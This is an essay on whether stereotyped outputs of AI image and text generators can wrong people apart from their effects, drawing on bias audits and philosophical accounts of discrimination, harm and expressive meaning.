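# Whether Stereotyped AI Outputs Can Wrong People Without Changing Anything

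## The accuracy defense and the question it leaves open

Generative models are AI systems that produce text or images from a written request. A request for a picture of "a nurse" or "a truck driver" doesn't mention gender or race, so the model has to supply them, and it tends to supply the expected ones. For example, it mostly shows nurses as women and truck drivers as men. Critics call such outputs stereotyped and want developers to change them. People who disagree can point out that most real nurses are women and most real truck drivers are men.

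Much of the argument that follows is about consequences, especially whether stereotyped outputs help keep occupations segregated. Another possible complaint, from moral philosophy and the philosophy of language, is that a stereotyped depiction can demean the people it depicts, and so wrong them, even if nobody thinks or acts differently because of it. This strong claim is easiest to understand as a response to the accuracy defense.

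### The defense and the usual reply

The accuracy defense is the claim that a model does nothing wrong when its depictions of a group match the true statistics about that group. Its holders could set it out like this:

1. A request for "an engineer", with nothing added, is a request for an ordinary member of a real group.
2. A depiction of a real group is at fault only if it misrepresents the group.
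3. The model's depictions match the true statistics about the group.
4. So the model does not misrepresent the group, and its depictions are not at fault.
5. If the statistics are themselves the product of injustice, the fault lies in the labor market and not in the model or its developer.

Researchers can check step 3 by counting. Step 2 is a moral claim, and no count bears on it.

The accuracy defense can draw on *The Bias Dilemma* (Deery and Bailey 2022), which discusses language models and distinguishes descriptive accuracy from normative correctness. A photograph of a man robbing a store is descriptively accurate if it shows his face as it was. Normative correctness means doing what one ought to do, a standard that the robber fails and that doesn't apply to the camera. Deery and Bailey imagine a camera called the iBlur, which blurs whatever is morally objectionable in a scene. It would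 be a worse camera, and it would also deprive the police of evidence they have good moral reason to want. By this reasoning, a model that shows half of all engineers as women, when a fifth are, hides a fact that anyone trying to change the profession needs to know.

The second horn of Deery and Bailey's dilemma is that a model left as it is may perpetuate or amplify the bias it learned, so they do not conclude that accuracy excuses everything. Xiang (2024), in *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who’s the Fairest of Them All?*, compares AI to a mirror to explain where biased outputs come from, but also observes that even an unwarped mirror will show a society's injustices.

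The usual reply to the accuracy defense is that people who keep seeing male engineers come to think of engineering as men's work, so fewer women enter it and the statistics stay skewed. On this view, a model that reproduces today's statistics helps perpetuate them, so its accuracy doesn't excuse its outputs.

Every link in that chain is a causal claim, so the reply depends on evidence. Some evidence supports it. *Generating the Modal Worker* (Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) cites psychological research finding that people who do not see themselves in a profession are less likely to think it attainable, and that role models who defy the stereotype raise motivation. But the study itself, like most audits of this kind, counts what models produce and does not measure how the outputs affect people. A handful of generated pictures might do very little to shift beliefs formed over a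 lifetime of meeting actual nurses and engineers. Tiny effects on many millions of viewers could still add up, but that would also have to be shown. If the effects prove negligible, the reply fails and the accuracy defense survives this objection.

### Stereotypes, harms and wrongs

How "stereotype" is defined can inadvertently settle the dispute. *Fairness in representation* (Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) reviews how different fields use the word. In psychology, a stereotype is an overgeneralized belief about a group, and it may be flattering, like the belief that Asians are good at math. Economists who study hiring describe an employer who cannot observe an applicant's productivity and so uses the average for the applicant's group instead. That average may be correct, but the employer may still misjudge the individual.

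The broader usage of "stereotype" in AI research covers accurate depictions as well as false ones. In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) count an output as stereotyping when it reflects beliefs about what members of certain groups are like and which attributes go together. A picture of a nurse as a woman fits that description no matter what share of nurses are women. If a stereotype had to be false of the group, the accuracy defense would succeed by definition, because no accurate depiction could be a stereotype.

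Shelby and colleagues drew their definitions from a review of 172 articles and frameworks. Researchers use the term "representational harm" for outputs that stereotype, demean or erase a social group. Allocative harm, by contrast, occurs when a system withholds goods or opportunities such as housing, jobs or loans. According to Abbasi and colleagues, the AI researcher Kate Crawford proposed the study of representational harm in a 2017 talk. Her example was a system that represents Black people as inherently more criminal, which she considered harmful even if no hiring decision depended on it.

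Crawford's example falls short of the strong claim because it removes only one effect, the hiring decision. The harm might still consist in other effects, such as what people come to believe. Some of the definitions that Shelby and colleagues collect are plainly about effects, such as those on people's sense of identity and belonging. But under the definition of demeaning, which they take from other researchers, an output casts a group as lower in status and less deserving of respect. That could be read as describing only the output.

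The word "harm" is part of the trouble. In *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) complain that most writing on algorithmic harm never defines it, and they borrow a distinction from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. A harm is a setback to someone's interests, meaning anything in which they have a stake. A wrong is unjust treatment, a failure to give people what one owes them. The two often occur together, but an automated system that justifiably selects an employee for layoff harms the employee without wronging anyone.

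The opposite case matters more here. A job seeker applies to two companies. Company A's hiring algorithm rejects her because she belongs to a protected class, while Company B makes her an offer that she gladly accepts. She disliked Company A and would have turned it down anyway. By her own account of her interests, she has lost nothing, yet Company A has wronged her by violating her right not to be discriminated against.

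So there can be wrongs without harm, and Diberardino and colleagues think AI research has overlooked them. But the example does not show that a stereotyped picture is such a wrong. Company A made a decision about a particular applicant, and she had a recognized claim against being judged in that way. When a model draws an engineer, there is no applicant, and it is not obvious who has a claim or against whom. A wrong also needs a wrongdoer. An earthquake harms people without wronging them, though the builder of a shoddy house may do both. Feinberg himself thought harmless wrongs were rare. Still, the distinction makes the strong claim clearer. If a stereotyped output is objectionable apart from its effects, it is probably better called a "wrong" than a "representational harm".

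### An occupation that is 20 percent women

Suppose that women hold 20 percent of the jobs in some occupation, and someone asks a model for 100 images of a worker in it, one at a time. The developer could have built the model to give mirroring, amplifying or balancing outputs. Mirroring outputs are sampled in proportion to the workforce, so about 20 of the images would show women, give or take 4 by chance. Amplifying outputs always show a worker of the more common sex, so none would show women. Balancing outputs show the sexes equally often, so about 50 would show women.

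It may seem that only the first is accurate. But accuracy over a batch and accuracy for a single image come apart. Pick a real worker from the occupation at random and ask how often the model's next image would have the same gender:

| Policy | Women in 100 images | Chance that one image matches a random worker |
|---|---|---|
| Sample in proportion | 20 | 68% |
| Always the likeliest | 0 | 80% |
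| Balance | 50 | 50% |

The 68 percent is the sum of the chance of matching a man with a man (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) and a woman with a woman (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). A system built to be right as often as possible about each worker would therefore never show a woman. Each guess would be the best available, but the 100 guesses together would badly misdescribe the occupation. The accuracy defense concerns statistics about groups, so it covers only the first row.

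Amplification can also come from the way stereotypes form. Abbasi and colleagues describe a model from economics in which people overweight whatever sets a group apart from everyone else. Suppose the workforce outside the occupation that is 20 percent women is evenly split. Men are then 1.6 times as common inside the occupation as outside it (0.8 / 0.5), and women 0.4 times as common (0.2 / 0.5). If people square those ratios, multiply them by the true shares and rescale the results to total 100 percent, they will perceive the occupation as about 98 percent male. Squaring is only an illustrative choice for the strength of the distortion, but the example shows how a stereotype based on a real difference can greatly exaggerate it.

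### How closely real models mirror

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, tested four successive versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator. They wrote five gender-neutral prompts for each of 20 occupations and generated 20 images per prompt with each version, for a total of 8,000 images. They then used face-analysis software to sort the images by apparent gender and compared the gender shares with 2023 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

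Women made up 48 percent of scientists in the statistics but between 1 and 18 percent in the images, depending on the version. For programmers, who are very close to the 20 percent example, the share was 22 percent in the statistics and 0 to 3 percent in the images. Averaged over all occupations, the four versions showed 20 to 31 percentage points fewer women than the statistics, and the newer versions were not reliably closer.

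The study has weaknesses. "Scientist" covers fields as different as physics, where about 20 percent are women, and psychology, where about 75 percent are, although the 1 to 18 percent in the images is too low even for physics. One reviewer checked the software on only 50 images. Some of the errors also don't fit stereotypes. Women are 82 percent of social workers, yet one version made them 22 percent, which looks more like a general tendency to draw men than an exaggerated stereotype about social work. This hardly matters for the accuracy defense, since a depiction that departs from the statistics in either direction is inaccurate.

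Commercial systems come closer. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, ran 75 prompts through 13 image generators in the summer of 2025 and found that the share of men in the images tracked the share in US labor data closely, with a correlation of 0.87. But the images still exaggerated the imbalance in jobs that men dominate, where men were 81 percent of workers and 93 percent of images. Amazon's Nova Canvas, by contrast, understated the real imbalance. Google's Imagen 4 Fast showed too many men both in the jobs men dominate and in the jobs women dominate. These two errors cancel out in its overall amplification score, which is near zero even though the images don't match the labor data.

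Text models often show the pattern in the second row of the table. Van der Linden and colleagues had four language models write over 1.5 million short profiles of workers in 41 US occupations. For two of the models, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, every profile for the typical occupation had the same gender. That gender was not always the real majority. Women are 20 percent of software developers, but they were 85 percent of the developers in profiles by Google's Gemini 2.5, which van der Linden and colleagues connect with deliberate tuning for diversity. The same model made 99.9 percent of housekeepers Hispanic.

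The accuracy defense therefore often fails on the facts, at step 3. None of these audits covers the newest models, and the spread among the older ones suggests that developers have considerable control over the shares. A defender can accept all these numbers and promise to calibrate the model. If a critic would then be satisfied with 20 women in 100 images, the complaint was about inaccuracy. A critic who would still object has to reject step 2, so the philosophical question is about a model whose outputs do match the real shares.

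### The no-effect case

Suppose a labor economist who already knows the figures for the 20 percent occupation asks such a model for one image of a worker. She gets a man, as she would four times out of five. She learns nothing from the image, feels nothing and deletes it, and no one else ever sees it. This is a no-effect case, meaning a stereotyped output that by stipulation changes no one's beliefs, feelings, choices or prospects. Has the output wronged anybody, perhaps the women who do that job?

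Many readers will deny that an output can wrong anyone if it changes nothing, and they may be right. The case is included to isolate one factor, roughly as an experimenter uses a control, and not because it is common or makes the critic's position attractive. A demeaning picture ordinarily both carries a message and influences people, so someone who objects to it may not know which of the two she is objecting to. Stipulating that the picture has no influence shows whether any objection remains. If one does, it also applies to ordinary cases, in addition to any harm they involve, and a finding that the effects are small would not answer it. On some accounts, a demeaning public message is wrong in itself, so an objection can remain. Whether an accurate depiction can demean is a separate question.

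A known hazard of this method is that people are bad at imagining that something has no effects. A reader who feels uneasy about the economist's picture may be thinking of similar pictures that do circulate. The picture is also private, so if the wrong depends on a public message, the economist's case removes that message along with the effects. A fairer test would put the same image on a billboard and stipulate that passers-by are unaffected.

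The stipulation also does not strictly rule out harm in Feinberg's sense. As Diberardino and colleagues point out, people can have a stake in almost anything, and a woman in the occupation might have a stake in how others depict women like her, whether or not she ever finds out. On that view, the image sets back one of her interests without changing her beliefs, feelings, choices or prospects. Whether such a stake should count as an interest is disputed, and anyone who thinks it should must still explain what is bad about the depiction.

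## The view that only effects can make a stereotyped output wrong

The simplest view is that a stereotyped output can be wrong only because of its effects. On this view, the economist's picture wronged nobody. The women who do that job have the same pay, prospects and reputation as they would have had if the model had drawn a woman, so none of them has grounds for complaint.

Someone who holds this view will reject step 2 of the accuracy defense, the claim that a depiction is at fault only if it misrepresents, because an accurate depiction may discourage people just as an inaccurate one may. The view is narrower than consequentialism, the family of theories that judge all acts by their results. A person could think that stereotyping is wrong only when it leaves someone worse off, and still think that breaking a promise is wrong even when it does some good.

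Philosophers have developed the view in most detail for discrimination.

### Lippert-Rasmussen's harm-based account

Lippert-Rasmussen's *The Badness of Discrimination* (2006) argues that discrimination, when it is bad, is bad because it harms people. It rejects the view that discrimination is bad because it is disrespectful, whether or not it harms anyone.

In *Private Discrimination* (2006), the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen starts by defining discrimination without assuming that it is wrong. To discriminate against someone is to treat her worse than others, or to believe that one is doing so, because she and they belong to different socially salient groups. A group is socially salient if perceived membership in it affects how people deal with each other in many parts of life, which is true of sex and race but not of having green eyes.

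Some acts that fit this definition seem acceptable. Guards who briefly separate prisoners by race during a race riot may be doing nothing wrong. A philanthropist who gives away everything he owns, but gives more to people of his own religion, discriminates against everyone else. Yet he may leave even them better off than if he had done only what morality requires. So something other than discrimination itself must explain why the wrong cases are wrong, and Lippert-Rasmussen proposes that it is harm.

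Harm explains many of our judgments about discrimination. People tend to judge discrimination more severely the more it harms its victims and the worse off they already were. They also tend to distinguish affirmative action from ordinary discrimination, which usually hurts people who are worse off. Harm can even explain why there is a special word for unequal treatment based on race or sex but none for unequal treatment based on eye color. If an employer treats one Black applicant as tainted, the stigma is likely to reach other Black people, including those who have never heard of her, a risk that green-eyed people don't face. As Lippert-Rasmussen (2020) observes in *Moreau on Discrimination*, people who complain of discrimination are almost always complaining, at least in part, that it left them worse off.

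*Harmless Discrimination* (Slavny and Parr, 2015), which presses the main objections to the account, takes its statement of the account from Lippert-Rasmussen's *Born Free and Equal?* (2014). On this account, discrimination is wrong, when it is, because people are worse off than they would have been in some suitable alternative situation without it. The obvious alternative is whatever would have happened otherwise, but one of Lippert-Rasmussen's own examples shows a problem with this choice. The head of a German university in the 1930s discriminates against a Jewish lecturer over a promotion. This forces the lecturer to emigrate to the United States, where he ends up much better off than if he had stayed. Compared with what would have happened otherwise, he has suffered no harm, so the head has apparently done nothing wrong.

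Lippert-Rasmussen considers two other baselines. In one, the act did not happen and nobody discriminated afterwards. In the other, everyone acted permissibly from that moment on. Both compare the lecturer's life in America with a career in a Germany where he was left in peace, and he may well be worse off by that comparison. A defender could also judge the head's act by the effects the head had reason to expect, since the good outcome was a coincidence.

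Lippert-Rasmussen then weights the harms using desert-prioritarianism, a principle from the philosopher Richard Arneson. On this principle, a gain or an averted loss has more moral value the larger it is, the lower the person's expected lifetime well-being, and the more the person deserves it. He doesn't put numbers on the weights, but made-up ones show how they work. Suppose, leaving desert aside, that we weight each change in well-being by dividing it by the person's lifetime level. An act takes 3 units of well-being from a woman whose level is 50 and gives 5 units to a man whose level is 100. Total well-being rises by 2, so a utilitarian, who simply adds up well-being, would approve. On the weighted count, the woman's loss is 0.06 (3/50) and the man's gain is 0.05 (5/100), so the act makes things worse.

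### Small harms in large numbers

A single act of discrimination may do almost no harm, but according to Lippert-Rasmussen, the harm tends to rise steeply once the same person has suffered a certain number of such acts. He therefore applies his principle to sets of acts as well as to single acts. An act that looks harmless by itself may belong to a set that is wrong because another set would have produced more moral value.

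Appealing to cumulative harm suits generated images, whose individual effects are probably tiny. But it is hard to show that a single act is wrong because it belongs to a harmful pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* entry raises the problem that one discriminator's contribution may be too small to affect whether the cumulative harm occurs. Lippert-Rasmussen makes a similar point against the philosopher Sophia Moreau. He notes that even if everyone agrees that global warming is objectionable, it doesn't follow that his flight to a workshop in Toronto was wrong.

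The difficulty is less serious for developers than for most discriminators. A bigoted landlord controls a few apartments, while a developer who changes how a model fills in unstated gender changes millions of outputs at once. Because the developer is choosing between whole sets of outputs, an effects-only theorist can criticize the policy without showing that any one picture did damage. She still has to show that the whole set did, and audits of model outputs don't supply that evidence.

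The view that only effects count is stricter than the considered position of Lippert-Rasmussen, the best-known harm theorist. In a note to his 2020 essay, he quotes a passage from the book conceding that harm-based accounts may be incomplete and that fairness may also play a role.

### Adler on messages

Someone who thinks only effects matter can still care about messages, because messages have effects. In *Expressive theories of law* (2000), Adler uses this point to separate two claims that legal scholars often confuse. A utilitarian who wants to satisfy as many preferences as possible will conclude that an official ought to make a certain statement if making it would do so. But she doesn't hold an expressive theory of law, because the statement matters to her only for what it causes. An expressive theory holds that the meaning of an official action bears on whether it is right, and Adler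 argues that such theories are unpersuasive.

Adler criticizes the law professor Richard Pildes, who defended a US Supreme Court decision against a voting district drawn to increase Black voting strength. In Pildes's view, the plaintiffs did not have to prove that the district diluted anyone's vote, because its bizarre shape sent the message that race had overridden every other consideration. Adler also criticizes Cass Sunstein, who had already moved some way toward Adler's position. Some critics object that tradable pollution permits treat nature as an ordinary good with a price. Sunstein replied that this is not a good objection if the permits save billions of dollars and protect the environment equally well.

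Elizabeth Anderson and Pildes replied to Adler, and his rejoinder, *Linguistic meaning, nonlinguistic "expression," and the multiple variants of expressivism*, narrows what his criticism can be taken to show. He agrees with them that the two sides had been arguing about different things. His criticism concerned linguistic meaning, which covers what a speaker intends to get across and what a sentence means by convention. Anderson and Pildes were defending the moral importance of the attitudes that an action manifests. In their example, a shoplifter's furtive glances express her intention to steal a purse, although she doesn't mean to communicate it to anyone. Adler says he never set out to challenge or endorse theories about that kind of expression.

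Adler's skepticism therefore applies to only some objections to a stereotyped output. His arguments about official statements may carry over to the objection that a picture is wrong because it asserts that women can't be engineers. They don't apply to the objection that it manifests contempt or indifference toward women, though a critic who raises that objection needs to explain whose contempt or indifference it is.

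### Harm as a change of mind

One version of the effects view in AI fairness research locates the harm in people's thoughts and feelings. In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) surveyed how researchers define representational harm and concluded that almost all the definitions point to observable behavior, such as derogatory language or discrimination. They think this behavior is a symptom of the harm, not the harm itself. They define representational harms as changes in how people think and feel about a group, or about themselves as members of it, that may in turn hurt someone.

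They describe such harms at three levels. At the individual level, someone may consider fewer occupations, or feel more stress or social anxiety because they fear confirming a stereotype. At the intragroup level, members who depart from their group's norms may face anger and rejection and feel pressure to conform. At the intergroup level, contempt may lead people to avoid or ignore members of another group who need their help. Psychologists already have questionnaires for many of these states, such as scales for social anxiety and group cohesion.

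Chien and Danks give the example of a user who asks ChatGPT for famous soccer stars and gets Lionel Messi, Cristiano Ronaldo, Neymar and other men. They suggest that a girl who plays might conclude that she has little chance of recognition, and a boy might come to see the sport as more male. These are hypotheses, since nobody measured the user before and after. Chien and Danks acknowledge that measuring such changes could take years of follow-up, and that it would be hard to trace them to one conversation.

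On this view, the harm depends on what an output does to people, so associating a group with something negative is not always objectionable. A model that depicts people with less education as less creditworthy may usefully describe the economy, and removing the association could lead lenders to approve loans without the support borrowers need.

Chien and Danks also need a baseline, and like Lippert-Rasmussen they don't just use the status quo. Suppose a model always shows white or Asian men when asked for a computer scientist. Showing a wider range of people might make some men less likely to picture themselves in the job, which is a loss to them. But Chien and Danks argue that these men were not entitled to an advantage that came from biased historical practices, so taking it away may be permissible. This is a good way to balance interests, but it doesn't explain how an output could wrong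 a woman whose mind and surroundings it leaves unchanged.

### Wrong without harm

Slavny and Parr describe Helen, an admissions officer at Cambridge. Because of her racist prejudices, she dislikes spending time around students with dark skin. She has also read *Born Free and Equal?* and believes it would be wrong to harm them. So whenever she rejects an applicant on racist grounds, she uses her connections to get that applicant a place at Oxford. The Oxford places are additional, so nobody else loses out. The applicants don't care which university they attend, and without Helen they would not have had an offer from Oxford.

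Slavny and Parr built the case to block the defenses available for the German university. Helen discriminates only when she can place the applicants elsewhere, so it is no coincidence that they escape harm. Her conduct adds nothing to a wider pattern of racism, because she hides it so well that people think she promotes racial equality. Measuring harm against a world without later wrongs makes no difference either, since nobody goes on to wrong these applicants.

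A defender of the harm-based account might say that the applicants still suffered a local harm, meaning a setback in one respect that a benefit elsewhere makes up for. On this view, they lost a place at Cambridge, or Helen offended their dignity, and Oxford compensated for it. So Slavny and Parr add cases in which the victim loses nothing. In one, a firm's staff vote on whether to appoint an applicant, and one of them votes against her because of her skin color, knowing that his colleagues have already agreed to appoint her. In another, a teacher hands out unjustified detentions but discriminates against pupils from ethnic minorities by sparing them, because she doesn't want their company.

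Slavny and Parr draw two objections from such cases. The conditions objection is that the harm-based account implausibly denies that harmless discrimination can be wrong. The explanation objection is that the account also misidentifies why discrimination is wrong when it does harm people. Suppose Helen has no connections at Oxford and an applicant simply loses her place. Another applicant loses a place through a clerical error, and neither ever learns why. Both have lost the same thing, but only the first is a victim of racism, so the size of the loss can't explain the difference.

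Slavny and Parr trace the wrong in their cases to how someone deliberates. Helen, the voter and the teacher each reason badly about other people and then act on that reasoning.

### Three ways to resist the cases

A harm theorist may suspect that readers are still responding to effects. A man who votes against applicants because of their skin color is a dangerous colleague, and readers told that this vote made no difference may still be reacting to what he will do at the next meeting. Slavny and Parr could stipulate that he retires tomorrow, but readers' feelings probably would not adjust that quickly.

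Another explanation of the intuition that the voter did wrong doesn't assume that anyone misread the case. It is a debunking explanation, which means it explains why people would have the intuition even if it were false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Arneson's suggestion that a society might do best to teach a rule against all discrimination, including the harmless kind. People often misjudge whether their own discrimination is harmless, so following the rule everywhere prevents more harm than judging case by case. Anyone raised on such a rule would feel that the voter had done wrong, even if only harm could make discrimination wrong.

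This is probably the best reply, but the origin of an intuition doesn't show that the intuition is false, and people presumably learn to condemn harm in much the same way. A debunker needs some reason to trust what people learn about harm and doubt what they learn about harmless wrongs. Evidence that people judge an act less wrong as they become convinced that nothing bad will follow would help. Arneson's suggestion could instead be read as a theory of what makes the act wrong, namely that it breaks a justified rule. But anyone who reads it that way has to accept the conditions objection, because the voter then acts wrongly while harming nobody. It would also be unclear whether he wrongs the applicant in particular, since the rule exists for everyone's benefit.

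A different reply is that people confuse a bad character with a wrong act. The encyclopedia describes an employer who fires a woman because he dislikes women. He persuades everyone that her work was poor, nobody ever discovers his motive, and she finds a better-paid job. Lippert-Rasmussen suggests in his book that the fault in such a case may lie in the man's character. Many permissible acts have ugly motives, such as pulling a stranger from a river only to impress a friend.

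This reply would make it permissible for an employer to fire a woman for being a woman, as long as he kept the reason secret and the firing turned out well for her. If she learned the truth years later, she would probably want an apology for what he did to her. But if the reply is right, he has nothing to apologize for except his character.

Other harm theorists still hold that the employer acted wrongly, and they widen the notion of harm to cover the case. The easiest way is to count the lost job as a harm even though the woman did better overall. But a disadvantage like this is part of the usual definition of discrimination, so every act of discrimination would be wrong to some degree by definition, including the philanthropist's and the prison guards' during the riot.

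The philosopher Ishida proposes instead that the employer frustrates the woman's reasonable preference not to suffer discrimination. This raises the question of what makes the preference reasonable. If it is reasonable because discrimination harms her, the argument is circular, and if there is some other reason, that reason explains the wrong.

Berndt (2018), in *Harm and Discrimination*, analyzes the wrong of discrimination by comparing a person's actual state with the state she would otherwise have been in. According to the encyclopedia, she proposes that being the object of a bad attitude can itself be a harm, of a kind that does not consist in lower well-being. Slavny and Parr doubt that such harms exist, and without independent support the category does look ad hoc. Accepting it also means giving up the effects view. If a picture can harm women merely by the attitude it expresses, without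 altering anything in their lives, then the strong claim is true and the remaining dispute is only about vocabulary. Anyone who counts a depiction as itself a lowering of women's status concedes the same point.

### The economist's picture again

The harm-based account easily yields the conclusion that the economist's picture wrongs no one. The picture probably isn't discrimination in Lippert-Rasmussen's sense, because no one is treated worse than anyone else. Nobody is worse off than she would have been without it. On Chien and Danks's account, it causes no representational harm either, because the economist's beliefs and feelings don't change.

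Some alternative baselines, though, can count a picture as harmful to people it never affected. One such baseline is a world in which the model never made the picture and nobody discriminated afterwards. Some women in the occupation will face discrimination from an employer next year, so they are worse off in the actual world than in that one. Taken literally, the comparison makes the picture harmful to them, although it played no part in what the employer did. A defender of this baseline has to limit it to wrongs that are connected with the act in some way, and the picture then counts as harmless again.

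Slavny and Parr's cases count against the general claim that an act without bad effects is never wrong, but they do not overturn this verdict. Each case involves a person with a racist reason, as does a slur muttered in an empty room. The economist's picture shows a man only because the model reflects the workforce, and nobody decided to leave women out. If a developer had set the model to draw only men because he thought women didn't belong in that occupation, the picture would resemble the racist's wasted vote, and many people would think he had wronged those women. That judgment would rest on his reasons, and another developer could release a model with identical outputs for innocent reasons.

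A critic of the ordinary picture therefore needs a wrong that depends neither on effects nor on anyone's bad reasons. The most likely source is a depiction's public meaning. An effects-only theorist has to give the same verdict in the billboard version of the case, where it is harder to accept. But advertisers pay for billboards because they influence people, so here too readers may be assuming effects that the case is meant to exclude.

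## The view that a demeaning public message is wrong in itself

Someone who thinks the billboard wrongs women even if every passer-by ignores it has to explain the wrong without appealing to the billboard's influence. Legal scholars and philosophers have developed such an account, first for acts of government and then for discrimination generally. On this account, an act can wrong people because of what it expresses about them, regardless of the agent's intentions or the act's consequences.

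### From voting districts to individual victims

The account grew out of *Shaw v. Reno* (1993), the case that Pildes and Adler later argued over, which concerned a bizarrely shaped voting district. In *Expressive Harms, "Bizarre Districts," and Voting Rights*, Pildes and Niemi (1993) asked what injury the Supreme Court could have had in mind, since nobody's vote counted for less. A rejected medical school applicant can complain that a racial preference denied him a fair chance at a place, but North Carolina's voters had lost nothing comparable. Pildes and Niemi concluded that the Court was recognizing an expressive harm, which results from the ideas or attitudes a government act expresses rather than from its tangible consequences.

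Pildes and Niemi thought that a court should look for the message an act conveys in its historical and social context, and treat the legislators' actual intentions as evidence at most. They also thought that expressive harms are generally social, not individual, because the damage is to shared understandings of how public institutions should work. Their version is therefore a poor basis for the claim that a picture wrongs particular women. It also leaves some doubt about whether the harm is an effect of the act. They mention that the state's endorsement of a bad value may be wrong in itself, but they also describe government acts as reshaping what people collectively believe. *Testing Shaw v. Reno* (Ansolabehere and Persily, 2015) examines whether districts like those in that case cause expressive harms, which makes sense only if the harm is something an act may or may not cause.

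### How an act can express what nobody feels

Pildes and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gave the idea a more general form, in which the victims are individuals. Their paper *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000) defines expression as the way an action, a statement or some other vehicle manifests a state of mind. A shrug may express indifference, and a sneer may express contempt. Works of art can express things too.

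An act can express a state of mind that nobody has. Musicians can play sad music without being sad. Similarly, lawmakers who deny Black people the vote merely to please white constituents pass a law that expresses contempt, even if none of them feels any. A critic of AI outputs will want to say that a model's stereotyped output can likewise express contempt for women even if its developer bears them no ill will, although whether a model's output expresses anything at all is a separate question.

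Anderson and Pildes say that a public standard determines what an act expresses, rather than private feelings. Teenagers who blare a car horn at night to summon a friend express a lack of consideration for the neighbors without having thought about them. A white hotel guest who drops his car keys into the hands of a Black man in a business suit, assuming that he is the valet, insults the man even if he sincerely protests that he meant no offense. The meaning depends on how the act fits with the community's other practices and its history. An act can have a meaning that the community hasn't noticed yet, as long as people could recognize it if they examined their practices. Anderson and Pildes think that men's routine compliments on their female colleagues' looks were insulting before most people saw them that way.

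To explain why expressing the wrong attitude is wrong, they start from the claim that morality is mostly about how to value people, and that valuing someone involves treating certain facts as reasons. A loving parent, for instance, treats danger to a child as an urgent reason to act. In their example, a man doesn't visit his mother in the hospital. He does nothing wrong if he stays away because he has a contagious illness, but he is callous if he does so to spare himself unpleasantness. The act is the same in both cases. His fault in the second is treating his own comfort as a reason to neglect her, even though avoiding unpleasantness is a perfectly good reason to do other things, such as turning off the television.

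An expressive harm occurs when someone treats a person according to a principle that expresses a negative or inappropriate attitude toward her. Suppose your neighbors casually toss beer bottles onto your lawn. You have to pick up the bottles, as you would if the wind had blown them out of the neighbors' trash can. But the neighbors show disregard for your interests only when they toss the bottles, and that disregard is the expressive harm. If they dump the bottles conspicuously as a declaration of enmity, they commit what Anderson and Pildes call a communicative harm, which involves an intention to send the victim a message. The word "harm" may mislead here, because the tossed bottles differ from the blown ones in that the neighbors failed to show you the consideration they owed you, which is closer to what Feinberg called a wrong.

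Anderson and Pildes think consequences matter, because caring about people largely means caring about what happens to them. But they deny that we can add expressive harms to other harms and minimize the total. In their view, respect limits the reasons we may act on, and we pursue good consequences within those limits.

They find support in a real case that resembles a no-effect case. In 1970, Richmond, Virginia, was 52 percent Black. The city annexed surrounding land, which reduced the Black share to 42 percent, and replaced citywide elections for its nine council seats with ward elections. Four of the wards had heavy Black majorities. The Supreme Court held that the new arrangement fairly reflected Black voting strength, so the annexation had no discriminatory effect. But it sent the case back to the lower courts, because the annexation would be illegal if the city's purpose had been to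 discriminate.

The Richmond decision suggests that an act can be objectionable without bad effects. But the Court was asking about the city's purpose, so its reasoning also fits the view that the wrong is acting for a racist reason, as Slavny and Parr's voter does when he casts his wasted vote. A case that supports the claim about public messages would need an objectionable meaning without an objectionable reason. Anderson and Pildes's hotel guest comes closer, although he acted on a prejudiced assumption. They also mention a foreigner who doesn't know that refusing to shake hands is disrespectful in the country he is visiting. His reasons are innocent, and it is much less clear that he has wronged anyone.

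The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson bases an objection on such cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a tourist who utters a slur because he doesn't know what the word means locally. If the slur hurts someone, or if the tourist was careless about finding out what it meant, the hurt or the carelessness can explain why uttering it was wrong. Without either, the word's conventional meaning doesn't seem to be enough to make uttering it wrong.

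A defender can reply that the relevant meaning is the attitude a reasonable observer would attribute to the agent, not the dictionary meaning of the slur. An observer who knows the tourist is innocent won't attribute contempt to him. This reply handles the example, but it makes the verdict depend more on what the agent knew and cared about, which was supposed to be only part of the evidence. The encyclopedia also describes Andrea Sangiovanni's reply that a demeaning act damages the relationship between two people by denying one of them recognition of an identity she values. That may well be a distinctive injury, but if it consists in making it harder for her to value herself, it is an effect, and a no-effect case excludes it.

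### Hellman's theory of demeaning

The law professor Deborah Hellman has another answer to the tourist case, because her theory requires more than an offensive message. In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), she asks when it is wrong to draw distinctions among people. Laws and employers constantly have to draw them, and most people see nothing wrong with a state refusing to license drivers under 16. But people also matter equally, a principle that Hellman takes as her starting point and doesn't argue for. So she needs to explain when treating people differently means treating them as less than equals. She answers that it does when it demeans some of them. To demean people is to express that they are less worthy of concern or respect, from a position of power that enables one to put them down.

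Whether a distinction expresses lesser worth depends on its context. Hellman (2014), in *Equal Protection in the Key of Respect*, compares two rules about who sits at the back of a bus. The segregated South required Black passengers to sit there, which expressed that they were socially inferior to white passengers. A small school district might send its high-school students to the back so that the youngest children can sit near the driver. That rule doesn't demean teenagers, mainly because they don't face a wider system that denies them rights and opportunities, as Black people did under segregation, and partly because teenagers like sitting at the back. Hellman also cites Justice Thurgood Marshall's observation that a "men only" sign looks very different on a bathroom door than on a courthouse door.

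The message also has to be about people's worth as persons. A teacher who tells a child who sings out of tune to mouth the words at the holiday concert expresses the view that the child can't sing. This may be unkind or bad teaching, but the teacher can think the child sings badly and still regard her interests as just as important as anyone else's. Hellman uses Stephen Darwall's distinction between appraisal respect, which responds to people's abilities and virtues, and recognition respect, which everyone is owed as a person. Demeaning someone is a failure of recognition respect.

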